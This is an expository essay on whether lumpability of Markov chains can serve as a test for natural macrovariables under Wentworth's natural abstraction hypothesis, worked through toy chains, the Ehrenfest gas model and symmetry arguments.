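# Lumpability as a test for natural macrovariables in the natural abstraction hypothesis

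## The natural abstraction hypothesis and what a test of naturalness must do

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about where high-level concepts come from. Its main proponent, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that the physical world makes some summaries of complicated systems far more useful than others, so very different learners, human or artificial, will arrive at roughly the same ones. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but anyone who wants to predict how hard it will push on a piston ends up using a few quantities, such as volume and temperature.

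Lumpability is an older idea from the theory of random processes. A random process is lumpable under a grouping of its states if the current group alone determines the probabilities for the next group, regardless of which state within the current group the system is in. Such groupings look much like the summaries Wentworth has in mind, which raises the question of whether lumpability, exact or approximate, identifies the variables that many kinds of mind should learn.

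### The hypothesis in three parts

Wentworth introduced his project in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), which splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters "far away". The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth considered the first two claims empirical and hoped to settle much of the third by proving theorems.

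His examples illustrate what "far away" means. A gear consists of an enormous number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. When balls bounce elastically in a box, chaos soon destroys all information about their individual positions and velocities, leaving only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume. An engineer can replace a resistor with the rule V = IR because, given that rule, the motions of its molecules are irrelevant to molecules in a distant part of the circuit. A sled's speed can be determined from about a dozen of the billions of things that might conceivably affect it.

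Wentworth proposed an experiment for each claim. He suggested simulating a realistic system in detail and measuring how small a summary can hold the information relevant far away, or checking whether people recognise the resulting summary. He also suggested training a predictor in a simulated world with known abstractions and looking for those abstractions inside the predictor. His eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that takes in an environment and returns its abstractions in a standard format. The algorithm needs a mathematical criterion for what to return, and lumpability is one candidate.

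Alignment researchers care about the hypothesis because people value trees, cars and other people rather than arrangements of elementary particles as such. Someone who wants an AI system to pursue or protect what people value has to translate between human concepts, the physical world and whatever concepts the system has learned. If all three parts of the hypothesis are true, the system will already have approximately the same concepts as people, and researchers can specify those concepts precisely.

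In *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's programme, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023) separate two hypotheses. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Wentworth's redundant information hypothesis is that functions of redundant or conserved information are the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Either hypothesis could be true without the other, and lumpability is an alternative only to the second.

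Some people also doubt universality. One commenter on Wentworth's project intro distinguished a "useful abstraction hypothesis" from a stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis". The success of low-dimensional summaries across the sciences supports the useful version. But alignment becomes much easier only if the unique version is true, and the commenter thought that competing schools within a single science count against it. Another participant brought up traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand what this island was for, and the navigators struggled as much with bird's-eye maps, even though both groups were crossing the same sea.

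### The vocabulary, on three light bulbs

We can introduce the terms with a toy system of three light bulbs in a row, each either on or off. Once a second, a device picks one bulb at random and flips its switch.

A *microstate* is a full description of the system at one moment. Three bulbs that can each be on or off have eight microstates, such as on–off–on. A *partition*, or coarse-graining, sorts the microstates into non-overlapping blocks. Sorting by the number of bulbs that are on gives four blocks, which contain one, three, three and one microstates. The *macrovariable* for a partition records only which block the system is in. Here it is the number of bulbs that are on, and a count of one or two does not determine which bulbs those are.

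A *Markov chain* is a random process in which the present state makes the past irrelevant for predicting the future. The bulbs form one, since the odds for the next second depend on the present pattern and on nothing earlier. A *transition matrix* sets out these odds, with a row for each present state and a column for each next state. The full matrix for the bulbs has 64 entries. The matrix for the count has 16:

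| Bulbs on now | 0 next | 1 next | 2 next | 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If one bulb is on, the device has a one in three chance of picking it, whichever bulb it is. In every other row, too, the chance of picking a lit bulb depends only on how many are on. The count therefore follows a Markov chain of its own, so the partition by count is lumpable.

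A different sorting puts the all-dark microstate in one block and the other seven, where something is on, in a second. This sorting fails because the second block does not determine the chance of going dark, which is one in three if exactly one bulb is on and zero otherwise. Knowing when the row was last dark therefore improves the prediction. If it was dark a second ago, exactly one bulb is on and the chance is one in three. If it was last dark two seconds ago, two bulbs are on and the chance is zero.

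Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them gives no further information about the other. Two thermometers in the same room rise and fall together, but for someone who already knows the room's temperature, a small error in one doesn't help in guessing the error in the other. The Markov property is conditional independence between past and future given the present. Wentworth's resistor example involves conditional independence between distant parts of a circuit given a summary.

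*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). When all eight patterns of the bulbs are equally likely, the microstate has an entropy of three bits. The count's four values then have probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so its entropy is about 1.81 bits.

The *mutual information* I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the average drop in the entropy of X when one learns Y, where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The mutual information between the count now and the count a second later is about 1.12 bits, and knowing exactly which bulbs are on now does not raise that figure. With the dark-or-not sorting, the present block gives only 0.03 bits about the next block, while the present microstate gives 0.20, so this coarse description loses most of the available information about its own future.

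### How predictability entered the discussion

Wentworth's mathematics starts from information at a distance, while the idea of self-prediction was raised by other people. In September 2021, he reported on six months of work in the project update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. Adam Shai replied by pointing him to computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist Jim Crutchfield and colleagues had built since the late 1980s. It groups the histories of a process by what they imply about its future, and these groups are called causal states. Shai saw important differences from Wentworth's approach but enough overlap to be useful. He also recommended the doctoral thesis of Crutchfield's student Cosma Shalizi.

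A physicist made the point again, more sharply, in the comments under the critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner, using hydrodynamic variables, which are quantities like the local density of energy or momentum in a fluid. The commenter was very likely Jess Riedel of NTT Research. Another participant calls the commenter Jess, and the comment describes research on the branches of the quantum wavefunction, which is Riedel's subject.

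Wentworth had traced the importance of temperature and pressure to conservation laws, and the comment agreed with him. It added that physicists often regard predictability as the most important practical feature of such variables. Most variables that one might pick to describe a system cannot be predicted from their own values alone, because their future depends on many other variables left out of the description. Hydrodynamic variables have closed equations of motion, in which only those variables appear. The equations may be deterministic or random, but they are at least Markovian. Everything else in the fluid is about as random as the conserved quantities allow, so nobody needs to simulate it.

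One reply linked this to a passage in Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* (2003), which defines thermodynamic macrostates as the coarsest partition that preserves the distinctions an observer can measure and has Markov dynamics. Observers begin with the variables they can see. If these show unexplained patterns over time, the observers postulate more variables, which refines the partition. They stop when the variables' present values predict their future as well as their full history would.

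A second reply came from someone who had independently arrived at a similar idea and raised it with Wentworth in person. As they remembered it, Wentworth was deliberately doing something different from a definition by predictability. They added that they might have misunderstood, and they gave no reason for his choice.

The two approaches are similar. Wentworth noted in his update that statistical mechanics already studies which information survives "far away" in time, and he wanted to extend the idea to every direction, so his approach includes prediction over time. The approaches differ in how far ahead the prediction must hold. Suppose one end of an insulated metal bar is heated. The temperature profile along the bar obeys a closed law, and the current profile predicts the profile a minute later very well. After a few hours the bar is evenly warm, and nothing is left of the starting profile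 except the total energy. A criterion based on information that survives indefinitely therefore keeps only the energy, while one based on self-prediction can keep the profile as well, which seems closer to how engineers think about metal bars.

### Five demands on a test

In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth discussed modularity, the division of a system into loosely connected parts. He said that a wrong definition of modularity will exclude some modular systems and include some that are not really modular. A definition of naturalness can go wrong in the same two ways, so a test of naturalness must avoid both errors. The disputes over the hypothesis supply three more conditions that the test must meet.

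1. **It admits familiar macrovariables.** Human-compatibility is part of the hypothesis, so a test that turned away the pressure of a gas or the angle of a gear would be a test of something else. It should also leave room for more than one level of description. Shalizi and Moore point out that physicists describe the same system by system-wide totals and averages, by local densities, or by how many molecules have roughly a given position and momentum. Theories at the first two of these levels are well confirmed for many systems.

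2. **It rejects arbitrary ones.** Shalizi and Moore give the extreme case: put every microstate into a single block and announce that the system, being in that block now, will be in it later. The forecast never fails and is worthless. Less extreme cases exist too. Whether the first and third bulbs match changes with probability 2/3 each second, whatever the rest of the pattern, so even someone who knew the full microstate could not forecast this variable any better than from its own present value. Few people would call it a natural concept.

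3. **It leaves few candidates.** Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine one learner that tracks a gear's speed and its temperature, and others that each track only some weighted sum of the two. Varying the weights gives a continuous family of abstractions, and two minds could sit close together in it without ever sharing a concept. Wentworth's answer, in the discussion of his project intro, was that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. He argued that people could not otherwise learn the meaning of a word like "snow" without an impossible number of examples. The alignment writer Charlie Steiner has objected that there may simply be too many natural abstractions. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* is a reply on which naturalness comes in degrees, according to how strongly efficient learning algorithms favour a concept. A graded test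 could meet this demand, provided that the top of the ranking is short.

4. **It does not depend on the observer.** In the AXRP interview Wentworth called abstraction mostly a matter of the structure of the world. Observers may still differ in which natural variables they use, and he readily grants that a tribe on the equator has no need of snow. What they must not do is decide which variables are natural. Shalizi and Moore make a related complaint about treating entropy as mere ignorance, since an ice cube would then melt because somebody had lost track of its molecules. Yet their own macrostates start from what an observer can measure. Chan, Lang and Jenner have a parallel worry about Wentworth's definitions, which depend on the choice of low-level variables.

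5. **It survives small errors.** Almost every abstraction leaks. In an example that Chan, Lang and Jenner adapted from Wentworth, one can describe a computer by its electrons, by the voltages on its chips or by an idealised logical circuit, and each step up works in most cases and occasionally fails. A test that only perfect summaries could pass would reject nearly everything outside a textbook. Tolerance has a price, though: if a variable passes with a small error, slight variants of it will usually pass too, and the list of candidates grows again.

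## Exact lumpability: when a coarse description predicts itself

The count of lit bulbs follows a Markov chain of its own and the dark-or-not sorting does not, and simple addition is enough to tell the two cases apart. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, gave the rule. Take two blocks, A and B. For each microstate in A, add up the probabilities of moving to the microstates in B. The partition is lumpable exactly when this sum is the same for every microstate in A, whichever two blocks one takes, including a block paired with itself. If p_ij is the probability of moving from microstate i to microstate j, the sum is

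Σ_{j in B} p_ij

and it must not depend on which i in A the system occupies.

If the sums are equal, every microstate in a block gives the same odds for the next block, so someone who has watched only the blocks wouldn't predict the next one any better by knowing the microstate. If two microstates in one block have different sums, starting the system in one gives different odds for the next block than starting it in the other, so no single table of block-to-block probabilities can cover both starts.

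### A chain with four microstates

Consider a chain with microstates 1 to 4, sorted into block A = {1, 2} and block B = {3, 4}.

| Present state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Total into A | Total into B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The system can cross from state 1 only to state 3, and from state 2 only to state 4. But states in the same block have the same total probability of moving to each block, so the partition is lumpable. The lumped chain has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8).

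The rule also has a compact matrix form. Let P be the full transition matrix and Q the lumped one. Let V be a matrix with a row for each microstate and a column for each block, with a 1 where the microstate belongs to the block and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying P by V adds up the entries of P block by block, which gives the last two columns of the table. Multiplying V by Q writes out the matching row of Q once for each microstate. The partition is lumpable when the two products agree:

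PV = VQ

Kemeny and Snell obtain Q by averaging the rows of PV within each block. They point out that any weights give the same Q, because the rows within a block are identical when the partition is lumpable.

The equation also covers longer forecasts. Since P²V = P(VQ) = (PV)Q = VQ², squaring the small matrix gives the correct two-step probabilities, and higher powers work the same way. Here, Q² gives a probability of 0.17 that a system in A will be in B two steps later. P² gives the same probability from state 1 and from state 2.

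If the second row is instead (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1), state 2 leads to B with probability 0.2, while state 1 still does so with probability 0.1. The probability of the next block then depends on earlier blocks as well as the present one. After a long stay in B, the system is in state 4 with probability about 0.75, and from there it can enter A only at state 2. If it then moves to A, it therefore has a probability of about 0.175 of returning to B on the next step. After a long stay in A, it is more likely to be in state 1, and its probability of leaving on the next step is about 0.135.

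*Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically disrupts the Markov property. In *Coalescence in Markov chains*, Grimmett and Holmes (2025) consider a transition matrix of random numbers, with each row scaled to sum to one. The block totals of two different rows then coincide with probability zero, so the chain's only lumpable partitions are the two trivial ones, which put every microstate in one block or give each its own. A nontrivial lumpable partition therefore reflects some special structure in the dynamics.

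### Strong and weak lumpability

Equal sums make the macrovariable a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. This property is called *strong* lumpability. A partition is *weakly* lumpable if the macrovariable is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution.

The weaker property is possible because, as Kemeny and Snell explain, the past can stop mattering for two reasons. First, all the microstates in a block may give the same odds for the next block, so knowing which one the system is in would not improve the prediction. Second, the microstates may give different odds, but the earlier blocks give no further information about which one the system is in.

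Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give an example of the second kind, again with blocks A = {1, 2} and B = {3, 4}. From states 1 and 3 the system moves to state 1 or state 2, with equal probability. From states 2 and 4 it moves to state 3 or state 4, also with equal probability. Each microstate amounts to a record of two coin tosses, the current one and the next one:

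| Microstate | Current toss | Next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | A |
| 4 | B | B |

At each step, the next toss becomes the current one, and a fresh coin flip decides the toss after that. The block shows only the current toss. If all four microstates are equally likely at the start, the blocks behave like a series of fair coin flips, and the current and past blocks don't help predict the next one. But someone who sees the microstate knows the next toss. The macrovariable is therefore a Markov chain, even though the microstate gives one bit of information about its next value that the blocks don't.

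The partition is not strongly lumpable, because a system that starts in state 1 stays in A on the first step with probability one rather than one half.

If a chain is irreducible, meaning it can get from any microstate to any other, we can check it for weak lumpability by testing only one start, the stationary distribution. This is the set of probabilities that a further step leaves unchanged. Peng (1996) quotes a theorem by Kemeny and Snell that if an irreducible chain is weakly lumpable, its stationary distribution is one of the starts that work. In the coin-toss chain, the stationary distribution gives each microstate a probability of one quarter.

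Strong lumpability is a special case of weak lumpability, as *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) explains. At the opposite extreme are cases like the coin-toss chain, where the probabilities of the states inside the current block don't depend on which blocks came before. Probabilists call this "exact lumping", but "exact" here doesn't mean "not approximate".

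Strong lumpability seems the better candidate for a test of naturalness. Weak lumpability depends on how the system was started, and Rosas and colleagues note that small departures from the stationary distribution can destroy it. It also leaves observers with different instruments in disagreement. In the coin-toss chain, one observer would see pure noise where another, with a better microscope, could forecast every flip one step ahead. Weak lumpability is still useful to someone who can only ever see the blocks of a settled system, since they would lose nothing by treating the blocks as a Markov chain. But it describes what that observer can see, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is about variables that would suit many observers.

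### The same conditions in bits

Entropy gives another way to state both conditions. Three forecasters try to predict the next block. One knows only the present block, another knows the whole history of blocks, and the last knows the present microstate. Their remaining uncertainty can only fall from each to the next:

H(next block | present block) ≥ H(next block | all blocks so far) ≥ H(next block | present microstate)

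For a chain in its stationary distribution, weak lumpability means that the first two quantities are equal, so the history of blocks adds nothing to the present block. Strong lumpability means that all three are equal, so the microstate adds nothing either. The three chains discussed so far give the following values in bits:

| Chain | Knowing the present block | Knowing all past blocks | Knowing the microstate |
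|---|---|---|---|
| Original four-state chain | 0.553 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Same chain with row 2 changed | 0.642 | just under 0.642 | 0.634 |
| Coin-toss chain | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The original chain spends two thirds of its time in A, where the next block has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and one third in B, where the entropy is 0.722 bits. The weighted average is 0.553 bits.

The changed chain is not lumpable, but knowing the microscopic details would add less than a hundredth of a bit to a forecast. The coin-toss chain passes the weaker test exactly, yet the microscopic details would add a whole bit. Whether a macrovariable is Markov therefore doesn't determine how much those details would add.

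Geiger and Temmel (2012) proved in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* that the entropy condition is equivalent to strong lumpability for chains that are irreducible and aperiodic. A chain is aperiodic if the possible return times to a microstate have no common divisor greater than one. They stress that the conclusion holds for every initial distribution, even though the entropies refer only to the stationary one. Someone who has observed only the settled behaviour of such a system can therefore work out whether a partition would remain lumpable after a disturbance.

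### Lumpability and informational closure

A macrovariable is *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past does. Write X for the microstate and Z for the macrovariable. In terms of mutual information, the condition is

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

for stretches of the future of any length. The coin-toss chain fails this test, with zero on the left and one bit on the right.

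Rosas and colleagues link strong lumpability to informational closure in their Proposition 4, which applies to Markov chains that are stationary, irreducible and aperiodic. If a partition of such a chain is strongly lumpable, its macrovariable is informationally closed. Conversely, if the macrovariable is informationally closed and is also a Markov chain, the partition is strongly lumpable.

The assumptions matter because entropies are averages. If a settled chain never visited some microstate, that microstate could have different odds of moving to each block than the rest of its own block does, without affecting any average. Irreducibility rules this out. Rosas and colleagues leave open whether the result needs aperiodicity, and whether it extends to chains that have not settled.

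The converse also needs the macrovariable to be Markov, as another of their examples shows. A system always moves through four microstates in the order a, b, c, d and then back to a, with a and b in block A and c and d in block B. The sequence of blocks is therefore A, A, B, B, repeating. Given only that the system is in A now, it is equally likely to be in A or B at the next step. But the exact position in the cycle can be worked out from the last two blocks, so the history of blocks predicts the future perfectly. The macrovariable is therefore informationally closed, even though the partition is not lumpable.

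A film of a pendulum has the same feature. One frame shows the angle but not the direction of the swing, while two successive frames show both. Physicists therefore include velocity in the state, much as Shalizi and Moore's observers postulate new variables until the present is enough to predict the future. Lumpability thus requires informational closure without memory. This seems a reasonable requirement for a state variable, though meeting it can take a more detailed description. In the four-step cycle, adding the previous block to the description recovers the full microstate, so the description is no longer coarse.

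A coarse description can predict less well than the microstate even when it includes memory of past blocks. Rosas and colleagues describe a four-state chain in which, for any starting distribution, the two most recent blocks make all earlier blocks irrelevant to predicting the next one. Knowing the current microstate still adds at least 0.18 bits of information about the next block.

### Counting molecules in the Ehrenfest model

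The Ehrenfest model is a simple picture of a gas spreading between two connected chambers. A microstate lists which chamber each of the n molecules is in, so there are 2ⁿ microstates. At each step, one molecule is chosen uniformly at random. It moves to the other chamber with probability q and otherwise stays. The row of light bulbs is the same model with n = 3 and q = 1, if a lit bulb stands for a molecule in the first chamber.

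Now let z be the number of molecules in the first chamber. At the next step this count

- falls by one with probability qz/n,
- rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n,
- stays the same with probability 1 − q.

The count falls only if one of the z molecules in the first chamber is picked at random and then moves. The probability of this depends on how many molecules are in that chamber, but not on which ones. With 40 molecules, there are about 138 billion ways to have 20 in each chamber, and all of them give the same three probabilities. The block sums are therefore equal, and the count is strongly lumpable.

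If q lies strictly between 0 and 1, the chain is also irreducible and aperiodic, so Proposition 4 applies and the count is informationally closed in the stationary distribution. If q = 1, as with the light bulbs, the count alternates between odd and even numbers, so the chain is periodic and the proposition as stated does not cover it, although the block sums are still equal.

The count also follows a simple law of motion. Its average change per step is q(n − 2z)/n, so it drifts towards an even split, and faster the further away it is. With 40 molecules and q = 1/2, the average imbalance halves in about 27 steps. A physicist would hope to find this sort of law for a gas, with no reference to individual molecules. The count is the most familiar lumpable variable in the model, but not the only one.

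The result depends on the molecules being interchangeable. If one molecule moved less often than the others, the odds would depend on which chamber it was in, and the count would no longer be lumpable.

Rosas and colleagues examine the Ising model of a magnet, in which each of many tiny magnets, or spins, points up or down. At each step, a randomly chosen spin may flip, with a probability that depends on how the flip would change the total energy. The total energy is informationally closed, but this result depends on their assumption that every spin interacts equally with every other.

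On a square grid where spins interact only with their neighbours, energy is no longer exactly lumpable. For a few up spins surrounded by many down spins, the energy depends only on the length of the boundary between up and down. A row of four up spins has a boundary of length 10, and so does a two-by-three rectangle. Flipping the spin at either end of the row shortens the boundary to 8, but no single flip shortens the rectangle's boundary. The two patterns therefore have the same energy but different probabilities for the next energy value. Since energy is one of the most well-established macrovariables in physics, exact lumpability looks too strict to be a complete test of naturalness.

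### The case for the test

When the condition holds, knowing the finer details doesn't improve predictions of the coarse description. In the Ehrenfest model, someone who tracks all 40 molecules can't predict the future count any better than someone who knows only the current count. Better instruments, longer records and more computing power wouldn't help either.

Grimmett and Holmes point out that one can simulate a lumpable chain by first drawing the next block and then drawing a microstate inside it. In the original four-state chain, a system in A stays there with probability 0.9, whether it is in state 1 or state 2. The present microstate affects only the second draw. When the system stays in A, that draw puts it in state 1 with probability 7/9 if it was in state 1, and 1/3 if it was in state 2. Since the second draw never influences which block comes later, a simulation that leaves it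 out has exactly the same block statistics as the full one.

Lumping can greatly reduce the number of states a model has to track. Forty molecules have about 1.1 trillion microstates but only 41 possible counts. Rosas and colleagues also describe a more practical case, a model of refugees moving between locations such as towns and camps. Simulating each person takes computation proportional to the number of people. But aid planners mainly want to know how many people will be at each location, and under certain conditions those numbers are lumpable. A simulation of the numbers alone is then exact, and the computation it needs depends mostly on the number of locations. Rosas and colleagues argue that lumpability also helps with control, because setting the macrovariable gives as much influence over its future as setting every detail would.

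The guarantee extends to waiting times. Kemeny and Snell show that the average time to reach another block is the same from every microstate in a block. In their Land of Oz example, each day's weather is rain, snow or nice. The chance of a nice day tomorrow is one in four after either rain or snow, so the two can be merged into "bad weather". The average wait for a nice day is four days from either one.

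Whether a partition is lumpable depends only on the transition probabilities. Two investigators who agree on the microstates and their dynamics must therefore agree on which partitions are lumpable, even if they have different goals. This gives lumpability a good claim to meet the demand that naturalness should not depend on the observer.

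## How many lumpable partitions a system has

Investigators who agree on a system's dynamics will agree on which of its partitions are lumpable. The number of lumpable partitions varies widely between systems. Some chains have only two, one that groups all the states together and one that keeps every state separate. In other chains, every partition is lumpable. A model gas of 40 molecules has over a trillion lumpable variables, very few of which are useful to physicists.

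### From two partitions to all of them

The Bell number of N is the number of ways to sort N microstates into blocks. Three microstates have 5 partitions, four have 15, and ten have 115,975. The partition that puts all microstates in a single block and the partition that gives each microstate its own block are lumpable whatever the dynamics.

Any other partition needs an exact equality between transition probabilities. Rosas and colleagues work through the smallest case, a chain with microstates a, b and c in which a and b share a block. This partition is lumpable if and only if

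p(c|a) = p(c|b)

where p(c|a) is the probability of moving from a to c. The probability of staying among a and b then matches too, because the two block totals add up to one. Random probabilities almost never satisfy such an equality, which is why the random chains that Grimmett and Holmes consider have only the two trivial lumpable partitions.

A partition of a larger system must satisfy more equalities to be lumpable. If a partition sorts N microstates into m blocks, every microstate after the first in each block must match the first one's total transition probabilities into m − 1 blocks. The total into the last block then matches automatically, because the totals sum to one. This makes (N − m)(m − 1) equalities. In the Ehrenfest model with 40 molecules, partitioning the microstates by the number of molecules in one chamber requires about 44 trillion.

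Geiger and Temmel cite a theorem by Gurvits and Ledoux that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all chains. This means any range of transition matrices, however small, contains a smaller range with no lumpable chains. A slight random change to the probabilities will almost certainly destroy every lumpable partition except the trivial two.

At the other extreme, a system's successive states are independent, like rolls of a die. Every row of the transition matrix is the same, so the rows have the same block totals under any partition, and all 115,975 partitions of a ten-state system are lumpable. Every partition is also lumpable if the system never changes state, as Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007) point out in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*, because each microstate stays in its own block with probability one. In both cases, lumpability gives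 no reason to prefer one partition to another.

### A trillion lumpable variables in a box of gas

Most systems of interest lie between these extremes, and the Ehrenfest model is a good place to see what happens there. At each step, one of n molecules, picked at random, moves to the other chamber with probability q. With two molecules there are four microstates. Write LR for the one with molecule 1 on the left and molecule 2 on the right. Of the 15 partitions, seven are lumpable for every q above zero:

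| What the partition records | Blocks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | {LL, LR, RL, RR} |
| Chamber of molecule 1 | {LL, LR}, {RL, RR} |
| Chamber of molecule 2 | {LL, RL}, {LR, RR} |
| Whether the molecules share a chamber | {LL, RR}, {LR, RL} |
| Number of molecules on the left | {LL}, {LR, RL}, {RR} |
| Whether they share a chamber and, if not, which is where | {LL, RR}, {LR}, {RL} |
| Everything | {LL}, {LR}, {RL}, {RR} |

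A physicist would want the number on the left as the variable, but nothing in the definition of lumpability distinguishes its partition from the other four nontrivial lumpable partitions.

The number of lumpable partitions grows quickly with the number of molecules. Suppose one of n molecules is red. Each step picks it with probability 1/n and then moves it with probability q, so it changes chamber with probability q/n wherever the other molecules are. The partition into "red molecule on the left" and "red molecule on the right" is therefore exactly lumpable, even though it leaves out the rest of the gas. *Functions of random walks on hyperplane arrangements* (2009) shows that, for any k molecules, the record of each one's chamber is also a Markov chain.

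Now choose any set S of molecules and record only whether the number of them on the left is even or odd. This parity changes exactly when a molecule in S moves, whichever one it is and whichever way it goes. The probability of a change is

q|S|/n

where |S| is the number of molecules in the set. It doesn't depend on the present microstate at all, so the parity is lumpable. In the row of three light bulbs, whether the first and third bulbs match is a variable of this kind. No two sets give the same partition, and 40 molecules have 2⁴⁰ − 1 non-empty sets, so the gas has about 1.1 trillion lumpable variables with just two values each.

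Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup's work explains why these variables give lumpable partitions. A right eigenvector of the transition matrix is a quantity whose expected next value is a fixed multiple, λ, of its present value. If the quantity takes only two values, its expected next value determines the probability of each, so the partition of states by value is lumpable. The parity of S, written as +1 for even and −1 for odd, is such an eigenvector, with λ = 1 − 2q|S|/n.

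Many variables still fail the lumpability test. *Limit theorems for projections of random walk on a hypersphere* (2009) notes that an arbitrary projection of this random walk is not Markov. With three molecules, for example, one variable that fails is the number on the left with the third molecule counted twice. A total of 2 can mean that the first two are on the left or that only the third is. The total can fall to 1 at the next step in the first case but not in the second. The test therefore rejects some arbitrary variables but accepts a vast number of others.

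Keeping only variables that change slowly, as temperature does compared with the motion of a molecule, removes only some of the rest. The eigenvalues show this. (Mark Kac solved the Ehrenfest model by finding its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, as *A non-local Random Walk on the Hypercube* (2015) recounts.) The count's expected deviation from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q/n at each step, so it halves in about 27 steps with 40 molecules and q = 1/2. The expected position of the red molecule, written as +1 or −1, shrinks by the same factor, because the deviation is half the sum of the 40 individual positions. Larger sets change faster. The parity of a pair loses half its expected value in about 13.5 steps, and the parity of all 40 molecules is equally likely to be even or odd after each step, whatever it was before. But each of the 40 single molecules ranks equal with the count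 in slowness.

One could defend tracking the red molecule, because if it were a grain of dust, people would have a word for it and might well track it. The parity of 17 molecules picked from different parts of the box is harder to defend. Exact lumpability is therefore a poor test of naturalness in this model, because it admits many variables, including arbitrary ones like this parity.

Rosas and colleagues recognise a related problem. Any part of a system that is pure noise is informationally closed, and two copies of the same process appear as separate levels. They propose comparing macrovariables by their epsilon-machines, the minimal predictive models built from causal states, and treating variables with equivalent machines as carrying out the same computation. Noise is then grouped with the constant variable, because in both cases the past doesn't help predict the future.

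This removes the parity of all 40 molecules when q = 1/2. If "equivalent" means that each variable determines the other, it doesn't merge the positions of two molecules, since neither determines the other. A looser reading, on which two machines are equivalent if their transition diagrams match, would merge the parities of all sets of molecules of the same size. That would still leave 39 kinds of parity, and it would treat all molecules as interchangeable.

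### Symmetry as a source of many levels

The 44 trillion equations in the Ehrenfest model hold because the molecules are interchangeable. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proposes that this kind of symmetry explains why so many systems have nested levels of description.

A symmetry here is a reshuffling g of the microstates that leaves the transition probabilities unchanged:

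p(g·y | g·x) = p(y | x)

for all microstates x and y. A collection of such reshufflings forms a group if it includes the inverse of each one and the result of doing any two in succession. The orbit of a microstate is the set of microstates that the group can turn it into. The orbits never overlap, so they make up a partition, and this partition is always lumpable.

To see why, take two microstates in the same orbit, x and g·x, and any orbit B. The reshuffling g only reorders the members of B, so the sum of p(y | g·x) over all y in B equals the sum of p(g·y | g·x). By symmetry, each p(g·y | g·x) equals p(y | x), so x and g·x have the same total probability of moving to B, as Kemeny and Snell's rule requires.

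Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, stated the same result for models of interacting agents, where at each step one agent in a chosen pair reacts to the other. If all pairs are equally likely, swapping any two agents is a symmetry, so the number of agents in each state is lumpable. If the agents live in two communities and mostly meet others in their own community, swapping agents from different communities is no longer a symmetry. The result then guarantees only that the separate counts for each community are jointly lumpable. Rosas adds a version that also covers processes with memory, with a necessary and sufficient condition for the orbits to be informationally closed.

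Rosas's main addition is the hierarchy of these partitions. Each subgroup of a group has its own orbits, so it also gives a lumpable partition. Its orbits fit inside those of the larger group, so its partition is at least as fine. In the row of three bulbs, allowing any swap gives four blocks, one for each number of bulbs that are on. Allowing only the two outer bulbs to swap gives six blocks, which record the middle bulb's setting and the number of outer bulbs that are on. Different subgroups can also give the same partition. For example, moving every bulb's setting one place along, in a circle, gives the same four blocks as allowing any swap.

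Some of these hierarchies look natural. Rosas and colleagues describe a random walker on a network of tightly knit communities, where all links within communities have one strength and all links between them have another. Suppose there are two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20. The walker's current community then follows its own Markov chain with five states, and the size of that community follows a Markov chain with two.

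In the Ehrenfest model, any way of dividing the molecules into groups gives a lumpable partition if one records how many of each group are on the left. For 40 molecules, there are about 1.6 × 10³⁵ such partitions. Rosas calls the total number of molecules on the left the coarsest informationally closed level of the model, but it is the coarsest only among the levels that come from swapping molecules. The parity of that number is also lumpable and has two blocks instead of 41. The size of the imbalance between the chambers, ignoring which is fuller, is lumpable too and has 21 blocks.

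These extra levels come from symmetries too. Switching a fixed set of molecules to their opposite chambers, in the microstates both before and after a step, leaves the transition probability unchanged, because two microstates that differed in one molecule still differ in only that molecule. Together, these switches can turn any microstate into any other, which puts all microstates in one block. The switches that leave the red molecule alone have two orbits, one for each chamber it can be in. The switches that move an even number of molecules from a set S also have two orbits, one for each parity of the number of molecules from S in a given chamber. Symmetry therefore gives no reason to prefer the count to the trillion parities, since it accounts for both equally well.

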